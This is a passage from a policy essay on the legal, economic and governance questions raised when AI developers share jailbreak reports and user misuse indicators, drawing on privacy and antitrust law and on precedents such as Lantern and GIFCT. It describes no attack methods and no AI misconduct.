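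### Passing on user data

The Act matters most for records about people, because it overrides privacy laws when a company shares a valid indicator. Without the Act, or for records it doesn't cover, those laws apply as usual.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a developer has to consider several narrower ones. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when companies that carry or store other people's messages can reveal the contents. One exception allows disclosures needed to protect the company's own rights or property. The law is much looser about account records, which a company may usually give to anyone except the government. It is unclear whether the law applies to chatbots. If it does, a developer could find it easier to give another developer a user's name than the user's prompts, which are probably more private for most users.

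The FTC can also act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, so a developer should tell users in advance that it may share signs of serious misuse. State laws add conditions. California restricts the sale of personal information and defines a sale as an exchange for money or anything else of value. A pool whose members contribute records in order to receive other members' records could arguably count as a sale, though the law also recognises security as a legitimate business purpose.

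The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to nearly any information that someone could link to a person, including many network addresses. A developer needs a legal basis for sharing this information. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which requires the developer to show that it has a good reason to share, that it needs to share the data for that purpose, and that the user's rights don't outweigh that reason. The regulation's preamble recognises network security and fraud prevention as legitimate interests. A developer that warns another about an account attacking hospitals would probably pass this test, but one that shares every account its classifier has ever flagged would almost certainly fail.

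Stricter rules apply to accusations of crime. Under the GDPR, companies may process data about criminal offences only under official supervision or where national or EU law allows it. A record that a named person tried to make a bomb could fall under this rule even without a conviction. European companies do share such information, but under much more supervision than the Frontier Model Forum has. Dutch banks, for example, keep a shared warning register of people involved in fraud, under a protocol that the national privacy regulator approved. The protocol limits whom they may list and for how long, and lets people object.

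The recipient, B, also has duties. It may have to tell the person that it holds the record, unless this would seriously undermine the purpose of holding it. B must correct errors in the record, and it generally can't close the person's account by a purely automated decision if the closure would significantly affect them. A company that violates the GDPR's main requirements can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

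A could send less personal data by first sharing only a hash of each email address, a scrambled version made with a secret key that B also holds. B would hash its own customers' addresses with the same key, and the companies would discuss only the accounts that matched. This limits what each learns about the other's customers, but the GDPR still applies because B could hash any address it already has and check whether it is on A's list.

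### European competition law and export controls

EU competition law resembles the American rules but can be stricter about information sharing. The European Commission may treat sharing as illegal if it makes competitors' future behaviour more predictable, even if they never discuss prices. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

A case about diesel cars shows how technical cooperation can break antitrust law. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen met regularly to discuss systems that clean exhaust gases. In 2021 the European Commission found that they had agreed not to compete on cleaning the gases better than the law required, although the technology to do so existed. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of about €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the arrangement. The Commission told the companies that it had no concerns about some of their cooperation, such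 as work on common quality standards.

AI developers could repeat the carmakers' mistake when they agree on how models should respond to dual-use prompts. Shared guidance on which biology questions are dangerous is probably lawful if each company remains free to block more than the guidance requires. An agreement not to block more, because stricter safeguards annoy customers, would be very close to what the carmakers did.

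In the EU, the NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law adopted in 2022, requires member states to ensure that companies can voluntarily exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and attackers' techniques. It doesn't exempt companies from competition or privacy law. Like the American Act, it fits weapons jailbreaks poorly because it was written for attacks on networks.

Export controls might restrict sharing the answers a jailbreak produced, but will rarely cover a description of the jailbreak itself. US law restricts sending certain sensitive technology abroad, and also counts showing it to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. If A's model gave detailed instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen, A could need a licence to send them to a European developer, or to a foreign employee of an American one. A can avoid most of this problem by leaving out the answers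 and reporting only how detailed and accurate its experts judged them to be.

The rules on hacking tools are somewhat more lenient toward defenders, because they exempt some technology that companies exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. Public information is generally exempt too. A is therefore least sure whether it can legally share the secret jailbreaks that its competitors most need to know about. The government's use of export controls in its order against Fable 5 has probably made developers more cautious about where the limits are.

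### When a warning becomes evidence

Companies also worry that a record written to help a competitor will end up in court. Suppose B receives A's warning on 4 May and still hasn't fixed the flaw on 20 May, when a criminal uses the jailbreak to write ransomware that shuts down a hospital. If the hospital sues B, its lawyers can demand the record and argue that B had known about the danger for more than two weeks. They might also use the record against A, since it documents how often A's own safeguards failed.

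The 2015 Act gives companies only partial protection. Under it, a company has no duty to share an indicator, or to warn others or act because it has received one. The Act also blocks lawsuits over the sharing itself, but it doesn't clearly block the hospital's suit, which would be over the harm B's product did. It doesn't keep the record out of court either. Companies that give indicators to the government keep any legal privilege they had in them, but the Act doesn't guarantee this for records they send to one another.

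This risk is real but easy to exaggerate. It is greatest for companies that collect warnings and do nothing about them. A record can help B's defence if it shows that B tested the jailbreak the same day and lowered its classifier's blocking threshold while it prepared a full fix. Refusing to receive warnings would not necessarily protect B, because the hospital could argue that a careful developer would have joined the exchange.

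Shared records can also lead to reporting duties. A California law that took effect in 2026 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. A warning from one developer is not an incident at another, but it may prompt the second developer to search its logs and find one, which starts the 15-day period. A company that wants to avoid reports therefore has a reason not to search. These searches are one of the main benefits of sharing for the public, so lawmakers should be careful not to burden companies that find a problem and fix it.

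Companies that report to the government also have to worry that their reports will become public. Meserole wanted agencies to explain when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies had volunteered. The 2015 Act exempts cyber threat indicators from disclosure, but a jailbreak that elicits weapons information may not count as one. Other exemptions in freedom of information law, such as those for trade secrets and classified material, would probably protect much of a report on such a jailbreak, though a company can't be certain in advance.

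Companies that run critical infrastructure could also speak to officials through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) until the Department of Homeland Security closed it in March 2025. The department had exempted CIPAC from the law that requires government advisory committees to hold open meetings and publish their records, so companies could discuss weaknesses in private. Over 19 years, companies had learned what they could safely say at CIPAC. They have no such experience with ANCHOR-CI, the council meant to replace it, and developers would want firm rules on confidentiality before they described an unfixed jailbreak there. CIPAC's exemption kept meetings private but didn't protect participants from antitrust claims or lawsuits, so copying CIPAC would not solve most of the developers' legal problems.

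### Proposals for a safe harbour

The simplest proposal for an AI safe harbour is to amend the 2015 Act. Daniel suggests that Congress renew it unchanged for a medium term, then use that time to add the kinds of information AI companies need to share. Congress could do much of this by extending the definition of a security control to include measures that stop an AI model from helping with serious harm. Information about a jailbreak that elicits weapons advice would then receive the same protection as information about a method of getting past a firewall.

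The administration has considered something narrower. On 12 November the Super Intelligence Force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relied on a Reuters account. Michael also described progress on standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Reuters presented these as ideas under discussion rather than new legal protections, which is another reason to be cautious about Emergent's report of a 12-month limit on liability. Agencies can promise that they won't penalise companies, but only legislation can stop a hospital or a customer from suing.

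An AI information sharing and analysis center would not provide immunity either. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes one through which AI developers and national security agencies would exchange threat intelligence. Its main concern is that an enemy could secretly corrupt a model during training. Members could share information about such attacks under the 2015 Act while it remains in force, because the attacks damage the integrity of a computer system. The center would still need an amended Act, or very careful rules, to handle weapons jailbreaks.

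For records about people, banking law is a more useful model than the 2015 Act. Since 2001, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act has protected American banks from liability when they tell one another about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. A bank must first register with the Treasury and check that the recipient has registered too. It must keep the information secure and use it only for limited purposes, such as deciding whether to open or keep an account. Congress could set similar terms for registered AI developers to share details of accounts linked to weapons or major cyberattacks.

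Critics object that safe harbours protect careless companies. A developer that could escape liability for a dangerous flaw by reporting it to competitors would have less reason to prevent it. Lawmakers can largely meet this objection by protecting only the act of sharing. The hospital in the earlier example could then still sue B for leaving a known flaw open, but it could not sue A for warning B, or use the fact that A sent a warning as proof that A was at fault.

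Privacy groups raised a different objection in 2015, arguing that the Act would let companies hand over personal information with too little control and that the government could use it for ordinary policing. The objection is stronger for chatbots, because people tell them about their health, relationships and legal troubles. A safe harbour that covered whole conversations would encourage developers to share far more than they need to. A better rule would protect technical descriptions automatically and require developers to document serious, specific evidence before sharing anything that identifies a user.

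The Forum's six members have been exchanging jailbreaks under existing law since 2025, and their lawyers evidently found the risk acceptable, so some may doubt that developers need new protection. But those companies spent about a year working out the terms, and they can afford excellent lawyers. A smaller developer that wants to warn a competitor this week doesn't have that much time or legal help. For technical records, it would probably gain most from a short statement by the Justice Department and the FTC confirming that their 2014 reasoning covers jailbreaks of every kind. The agencies could issue one without waiting for Congress.

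## Would developers contribute, and who bears the errors?

A developer that is legally allowed to share its records may still choose not to. Suppose developers A and B each find jailbreaks that the other has missed. A benefits from B's records whether or not it shares its own. Sharing takes staff time, reveals where A's safeguards failed and helps a competitor catch up on safety. B has the same reasons to hold back, so the two may share nothing even though both would gain from an exchange.

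If developers do share indicators, they will also spread their mistakes. If one developer wrongly reports a user, that user could lose access to another developer's models too.

### Two economic models of sharing

Economists took up this problem soon after the first ISACs opened. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. Each tries to minimise:

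expected cost = probability of a breach × loss from a breach + security spending

When one firm shares what it learns, part of its spending also protects the other. In the simplest version of the model, this help replaces the recipient's own spending. Suppose each firm would spend $10 million if it were alone, and a firm that shares passes on half the benefit of whatever it spends. The model then gives these results:

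| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A spends $6.7 million, B spends $6.7 million | A spends $10 million, B spends $5 million |
| A withholds | A spends $5 million, B spends $10 million | A spends $10 million, B spends $10 million |

The firms are equally secure in all four cases, so only their costs differ. If both share, each saves $3.3 million. But A can save another $1.7 million by withholding, because B then has to spend more and A still gets half the benefit. B has the same incentive. Gordon and colleagues show that if firms are free to choose how much they share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. They cite a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10% of respondents said they notified an ISAC after a security incident, and about 48% notified nobody. These figures fit the model, though some firms may have kept quiet to protect their reputations.

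A gains by withholding only if B keeps sharing. In the model, the firms choose once, but a few large AI developers would deal with one another for years, so B could stop sending records when it noticed that A had stopped. Withholding is probably a less severe problem in a small group whose members can see who contributes.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result. They modeled two firms, A and B, that sell competing products and decide how much to invest in security, how much information to share and what to charge. When A shares, customers become more confident in B's product, so B can raise its price. A can then raise its own price without losing as many customers. When either firm shares or invests more, the other does more of both. The incentive to share is stronger for large firms and for firms whose products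 are close substitutes. But shared information can leak and drive customers away, so the firms never share everything.

The models differ mainly in what they assume about customers. Gordon and colleagues assume that sharing affects only the firms' costs, so each firm relies on the other's work and does less itself. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that sharing also increases sales, which gives each firm a reason to do more. If sharing reduces a competitor's sales instead, the firms in their model share nothing either. If the cost of security rises with sales, sharing lowers the competitor's costs and makes it more likely to cut its prices, which weakens the incentive to share.

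In both models, firms left to themselves do less than would be best for society. Gal-Or and Ghose conclude that the law should let competitors coordinate how much they share but not their prices.

### Do safeguards win customers?

Some customers will pay for strong safeguards. A bank that lets an AI agent read its email, for example, wants a model that ignores instructions hidden in messages. But a programmer or a biology student mostly notices a safeguard when it blocks a harmless request. Most victims of a weapons jailbreak would not be the developer's customers. Gordon and colleagues don't count harm to outsiders, so AI developers may fall even further short of what society needs than the firms in their model.

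Customers also can't reward sharing that they don't know about. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't publish what each member contributes, so customers can't tell a member that shares a lot from one that shares nothing.

Public safety ratings could change this, but the best-known one doesn't yet. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers. Anthropic came first with a C+, and three companies failed. The "information sharing" grade depends on public disclosures, such as the instructions a company gives its models on how to behave and its reports of serious incidents. A developer gets no credit for privately warning a competitor about a jailbreak, and the warning may help the competitor get a better grade.

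The same index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Sharing a jailbreak is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that these companies don't want to bear the burden of safety alone and would contribute more readily if they could see others doing so.

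A competitor's report can also do damage. Gordon and colleagues assume that neither firm profits when the other suffers a breach, and note that a firm that did profit would have another reason to keep quiet. In AI, a failure at B might send customers to A, but it might also hurt both. After Amazon's report about Fable 5 led the government to force the model offline, an OpenAI model faced similar restrictions, according to the Future of Life Institute. Developers therefore share an interest in fixing one another's jailbreaks before officials step in, but they also have reason to worry about what a recipient will tell those officials. A sharing agreement could require members who report a competitor's flaw to the government to tell the competitor at the same time.

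### Getting members to contribute

The Tech Coalition, an industry group, has tried to solve the contribution problem in its Lantern programme. Since 2023, companies have used Lantern to exchange signals about child sexual abuse online, such as web addresses, hashes of images and details of accounts. Members agree to contribute regularly, which they can do by sending signals, commenting on other companies' signals or reporting what they found when they investigated one.

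According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 23 of the 31 members met this standard in 2025, up from 12 the year before. The number that sent signals rose from 8 to 15, and the number that reported results rose from 9 to 21. Flexible expectations seem to have helped, although about half the members still sent no signals. AI developers might do worse, because withholding jailbreak and misuse indicators would probably look less bad to the public than withholding evidence of child abuse.

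A jailbreak pool could adopt the same rule. A small developer that rarely finds new jailbreaks could test other members' jailbreaks on its own model and report which safeguard stopped them. A stricter rule that required members to send one record for each one they received would exclude such developers and encourage the rest to split one finding into several records.

Gal-Or and Ghose also found that both firms share more if one commits before the other decides. A leading developer could publicly promise to send every universal jailbreak it confirms to the other members within, say, three days. The promise would be more credible if the Forum's staff recorded the dates.

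Governments could instead make sharing compulsory, but this might weaken developers' own security. Gordon and colleagues show that when firms have to share, their total costs fall, but each spends no more on security than before and may end up less secure. In one numerical example, a firm that receives shared information cuts its own security spending by about 8%, and its probability of a breach rises by about 4%. A law requiring developers to share jailbreaks would therefore work better alongside minimum standards for their own testing.

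Gordon and colleagues propose charging each firm for the other's actual losses and paying it a fixed subsidy in return. Each firm would then have to consider the harm it could have prevented by sharing. This would be very hard to do for jailbreaks, because nobody can reliably measure the harm a jailbreak causes or trace it to a warning that a particular company failed to send. The economists also suggest paying firms according to how much they share, but warn that badly designed incentives could encourage breaches. Paying for each jailbreak record would reward trivial or invented ones. Suspending members that go a year without contributing would be simpler.

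### Companies outside the group

Of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, the four that belong to the Frontier Model Forum ranked above the five that don't (Z.ai, Alibaba, SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Mistral). The index covers much more than resistance to jailbreaks, but the ranking illustrates a dilemma for the Forum, because the companies that could benefit most from its members' help may also be the ones its members would least trust with a working jailbreak.

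The Frontier Model Forum hasn't announced what other developers must do to join its planned pilot. Clear security requirements would give applicants something to work towards and reduce the antitrust risk of turning a competitor away.

Sharing with Chinese developers is the hardest case. American companies accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models and will hesitate to tell them how American safeguards fail. But a criminal can use a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, so American developers would gain if that model's safeguards improved. They could describe a jailbreak technique in general terms and keep the prompt and the details of their own safeguards private. Developers of open models could use such a warning to protect their next release.

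Small companies face a different problem because they may receive records they can't evaluate. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) has dealt with this for years. It runs a database of hashes of terrorist images, videos and texts, which members use to find copies on their own services. Four technology companies founded GIFCT in 2017, and it had 33 members by the end of 2024. Seven more companies, including Anthropic, joined in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

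Douek argues in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020) that large members of such groups effectively decide what small ones remove. A small platform can in theory check each match, but it seldom has the staff, so it must either accept the database as it is or not use it. A deployer that received a jailbreak pool's detection rules would be in much the same position.

Yet Douek also describes a case in which exclusion from GIFCT could have led to more censorship. One man in Poland ran JustPaste.it, a free text-sharing website that supporters of the Islamic State began to use for propaganda. He struggled to moderate content in Arabic. One option was to remove all of it, but he found a more precise method by joining GIFCT. An AI deployer without good tools may likewise block every question about viruses when a better classifier would block only a few.

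Lantern limits its reach to build trust. Applicants must show that they have trained staff who can investigate signals by hand, and privacy policies that tell users how the company shares their data. They also sign a legal agreement with the other members. If the suspected offender is a child, the sender shares the signal only with the company directly concerned. An AI pool could restrict its most sensitive misuse indicators in the same way.

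Lantern may itself become a channel for AI developers. Its members shared 32,729 keywords and AI prompts in 2025, and the Tech Coalition plans a group for companies that offer AI services.

### How one mistake reaches several companies

In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit that lists child abuse images so that internet companies can block them, mistakenly added an album cover by the rock band Scorpions to its list. Internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page, which also stopped most British users from editing anything on Wikipedia. Douek uses this case to show that shared lists can cause unexpected damage even when nearly everyone agrees on what they should contain.

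Errors in a shared pool of misuse indicators would multiply. Suppose developer A reports 1,000 accounts and is wrong about 5% of them. If each of those 50 innocent users also has an account with each of two other developers, and those developers close every account that matches, A's mistakes cause another 100 wrongful closures. If the two developers investigate first and clear 80% of the innocent users, the number falls to 20.

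A mistake can also appear to gain support as it spreads. If B closes an account because of A's report and then files its own report, C sees two reports that rest on the same evidence. Something like this may have happened in 2019, when Twitter, Facebook and Google removed accounts they linked to a Chinese campaign against protesters in Hong Kong. Facebook said it had acted on a tip from Twitter, and Google said its findings were consistent with Twitter's and Facebook's. Researchers then found that Twitter had also removed innocent accounts. Twitter was the only one of the three to publish its data, and Douek notes that it received most of the criticism. Other companies may have concluded that it is safer to publish nothing.

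### GIFCT and its critics

Douek uses the term "content cartels" for arrangements in which platforms jointly remove content or people without adequate oversight, and GIFCT's database is a main example. In 2020 outsiders could not see what the database contained or who had added an item, and they had no established way to audit or challenge an entry. GIFCT reported how many hashes it had added. Douek argued that this would encourage members to add more hashes but not more accurate ones. According to Just Security, dozens of civil society groups had raised concerns about the lack of transparency when the database held about 200,000 hashes.

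Critics also questioned what the companies looked for. GIFCT hired BSR, a business and human rights consultancy, to assess its work. GIFCT acknowledged BSR's finding that many of the people it consulted thought the database focused too much on Islamist content and too little on white supremacists. An error rate alone would not reveal this kind of bias, since every item in the database could be correctly included.

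GIFCT replies that a match doesn't automatically lead to removal. Its *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* explains that members check the content against their own rules and don't exchange user data. GIFCT's staff have also taken over management of the database from the member companies. GIFCT (2022) announced the findings of its first review of a sample of hashes, along with procedures for dealing with inaccuracies. A later working group examined what the database should include, and START, a terrorism research centre, helped produce recommendations on accuracy and transparency. GIFCT planned to adopt these during 2025, according to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*.

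These changes address Douek's complaints about governance better than those about measurement. The GIFCT (2025) summary of the 2024 report still gives the size of the database, 408,000 distinct items, but not the share of items that are correct. The promise that members will check every match is also of little use at companies that lack the staff to do it.

### What Lantern has achieved

Lantern has stricter rules. A person must review each signal before a company uploads it, and each recipient must investigate before acting. Lantern doesn't support automatic enforcement. The Tech Coalition publishes what members report having done because of the signals, beyond any action by the original sender. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* gives the earlier figures:

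| Action by companies that received signals | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Members shared 983,602 signals in 2025, nearly as many as in all earlier years combined, yet they acted against 69% fewer accounts. The Tech Coalition warns against reading too much into yearly changes, because reporting is voluntary and companies keep changing how they count. But it wants members to send newer signals, because some concern activity that recipients have already dealt with. It also wants more account details, which made up only 0.7% of signals in 2025.

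A few good signals can be more useful than thousands of hashes. In one case, Meta investigated an abuse network and shared what it found. The payments company Block then identified 18 accounts that appeared to be buying or selling abuse material. Block would have had difficulty recognising these accounts from their transactions alone. Microsoft found several related Xbox accounts. Police later confirmed that Meta's information contributed to an investigation that led to several arrests. The Tech Coalition naturally chose its best cases to publish, but they show that offenders use several companies' services and that context from one company can help another find them.

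Lantern's figures reveal much less about its mistakes. Members withdrew 44,210 signals in 2025, some only because their retention period had ended. The Tech Coalition retains only the date and type of a withdrawn signal, so the total doesn't show how many were wrong. The coalition also doesn't publish how many users lost their accounts by mistake or appealed successfully.

The Tech Coalition also hired BSR to assess Lantern's risks to human rights. BSR did so before the launch, so it could not measure errors in use. BSR warned that legal pressure might lead companies to act on signals automatically, despite the programme's voluntary approach. AI developers could face the same pressure if they feared a court would treat a warning they had not acted on as evidence of negligence.

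A shared pool of AI misuse indicators would probably produce more mistakes than Lantern, because child abuse images are illegal almost everywhere and comparatively easy to define, whereas dual-use prompts are hard to judge. In this respect, AI misuse is closer to terrorist content, which journalists and academics sometimes share for good reasons. The mistakes may also harm some groups more than others. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* argues that wrongful enforcement is more likely to affect groups such as Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages.

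### Planted records

Some false records will be deliberate. Planting a false misuse indicator may take even less skill than doctoring a jailbreak to corrupt a classifier. Someone who steals a researcher's account could use it to ask for weapons advice until the developer closes it and warns other companies. The researcher would then have to persuade each company that somebody else wrote the prompts.

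Admitting only vetted companies makes a pool harder to attack directly, but it doesn't stop this trick, because the company that sends the false record believes it. A dishonest member could also report a competitor's testers, who send dangerous prompts as part of their work. Developers could reduce this risk by registering their testing accounts with the pool's operator.

Governments may want to add records too. When social media companies first discussed a shared terrorism database in 2016, one technology official feared that governments "would all come knocking". According to BSR, Lantern's members promise not to accept signals directly from governments, and to disclose within 14 days any government request or attempt to gain access. An AI pool could hardly refuse all government information, since intelligence agencies may know about a weapons plot that no developer can see. But it could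 label government records clearly and forbid members from closing an account based on those records alone.

### Protecting users from shared errors

Each record should carry a source rating that shows how the sender got its information and whether anyone has independently confirmed it. A developer that has read a customer's malware prompts has much better evidence than one that has only noticed a suspicious payment. The pool's operator could also track how often each sender's records prove wrong, even if it hides the sender's name from other members.

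Misuse indicators need expiry dates, because otherwise a person could remain under suspicion for years after one mistaken report. Members could, for example, delete a network address after 30 days and an account record after a year unless they had new evidence.

Local review would prevent the most harm. Before B closes an account, someone at B should look for evidence in B's own logs. If the threat is too urgent to wait for this review, B can block the account's access to dangerous abilities for a few days and leave the rest of the service working.

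Users who lose an account also need a way to appeal. Douek argues that a successful challenge at one company should correct the shared database, so that the user doesn't have to appeal to each company separately. Lantern's rules make this harder, because only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. An AI pool should let its operator suspend a disputed record immediately and notify every company that received it. Developers should normally tell users when another company's report contributed to a ban, although they may have to wait if the police are investigating.

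Finally, the pool should publish its error rate. An outside auditor could check a random sample of records each year. If 8 out of 400 were wrong, the error rate for the whole pool would probably be between 1% and 4%. The operator could publish this figure along with the number of bans, the number of successful appeals and the average time to correct a mistake. BSR warned that too much openness about Lantern could help criminals evade it, and suggested showing some information only to selected outsiders, but an attacker would learn very little from these totals. Publishing how much each member contributes would also let customers and safety raters see which developers were sharing records and which were only collecting them.
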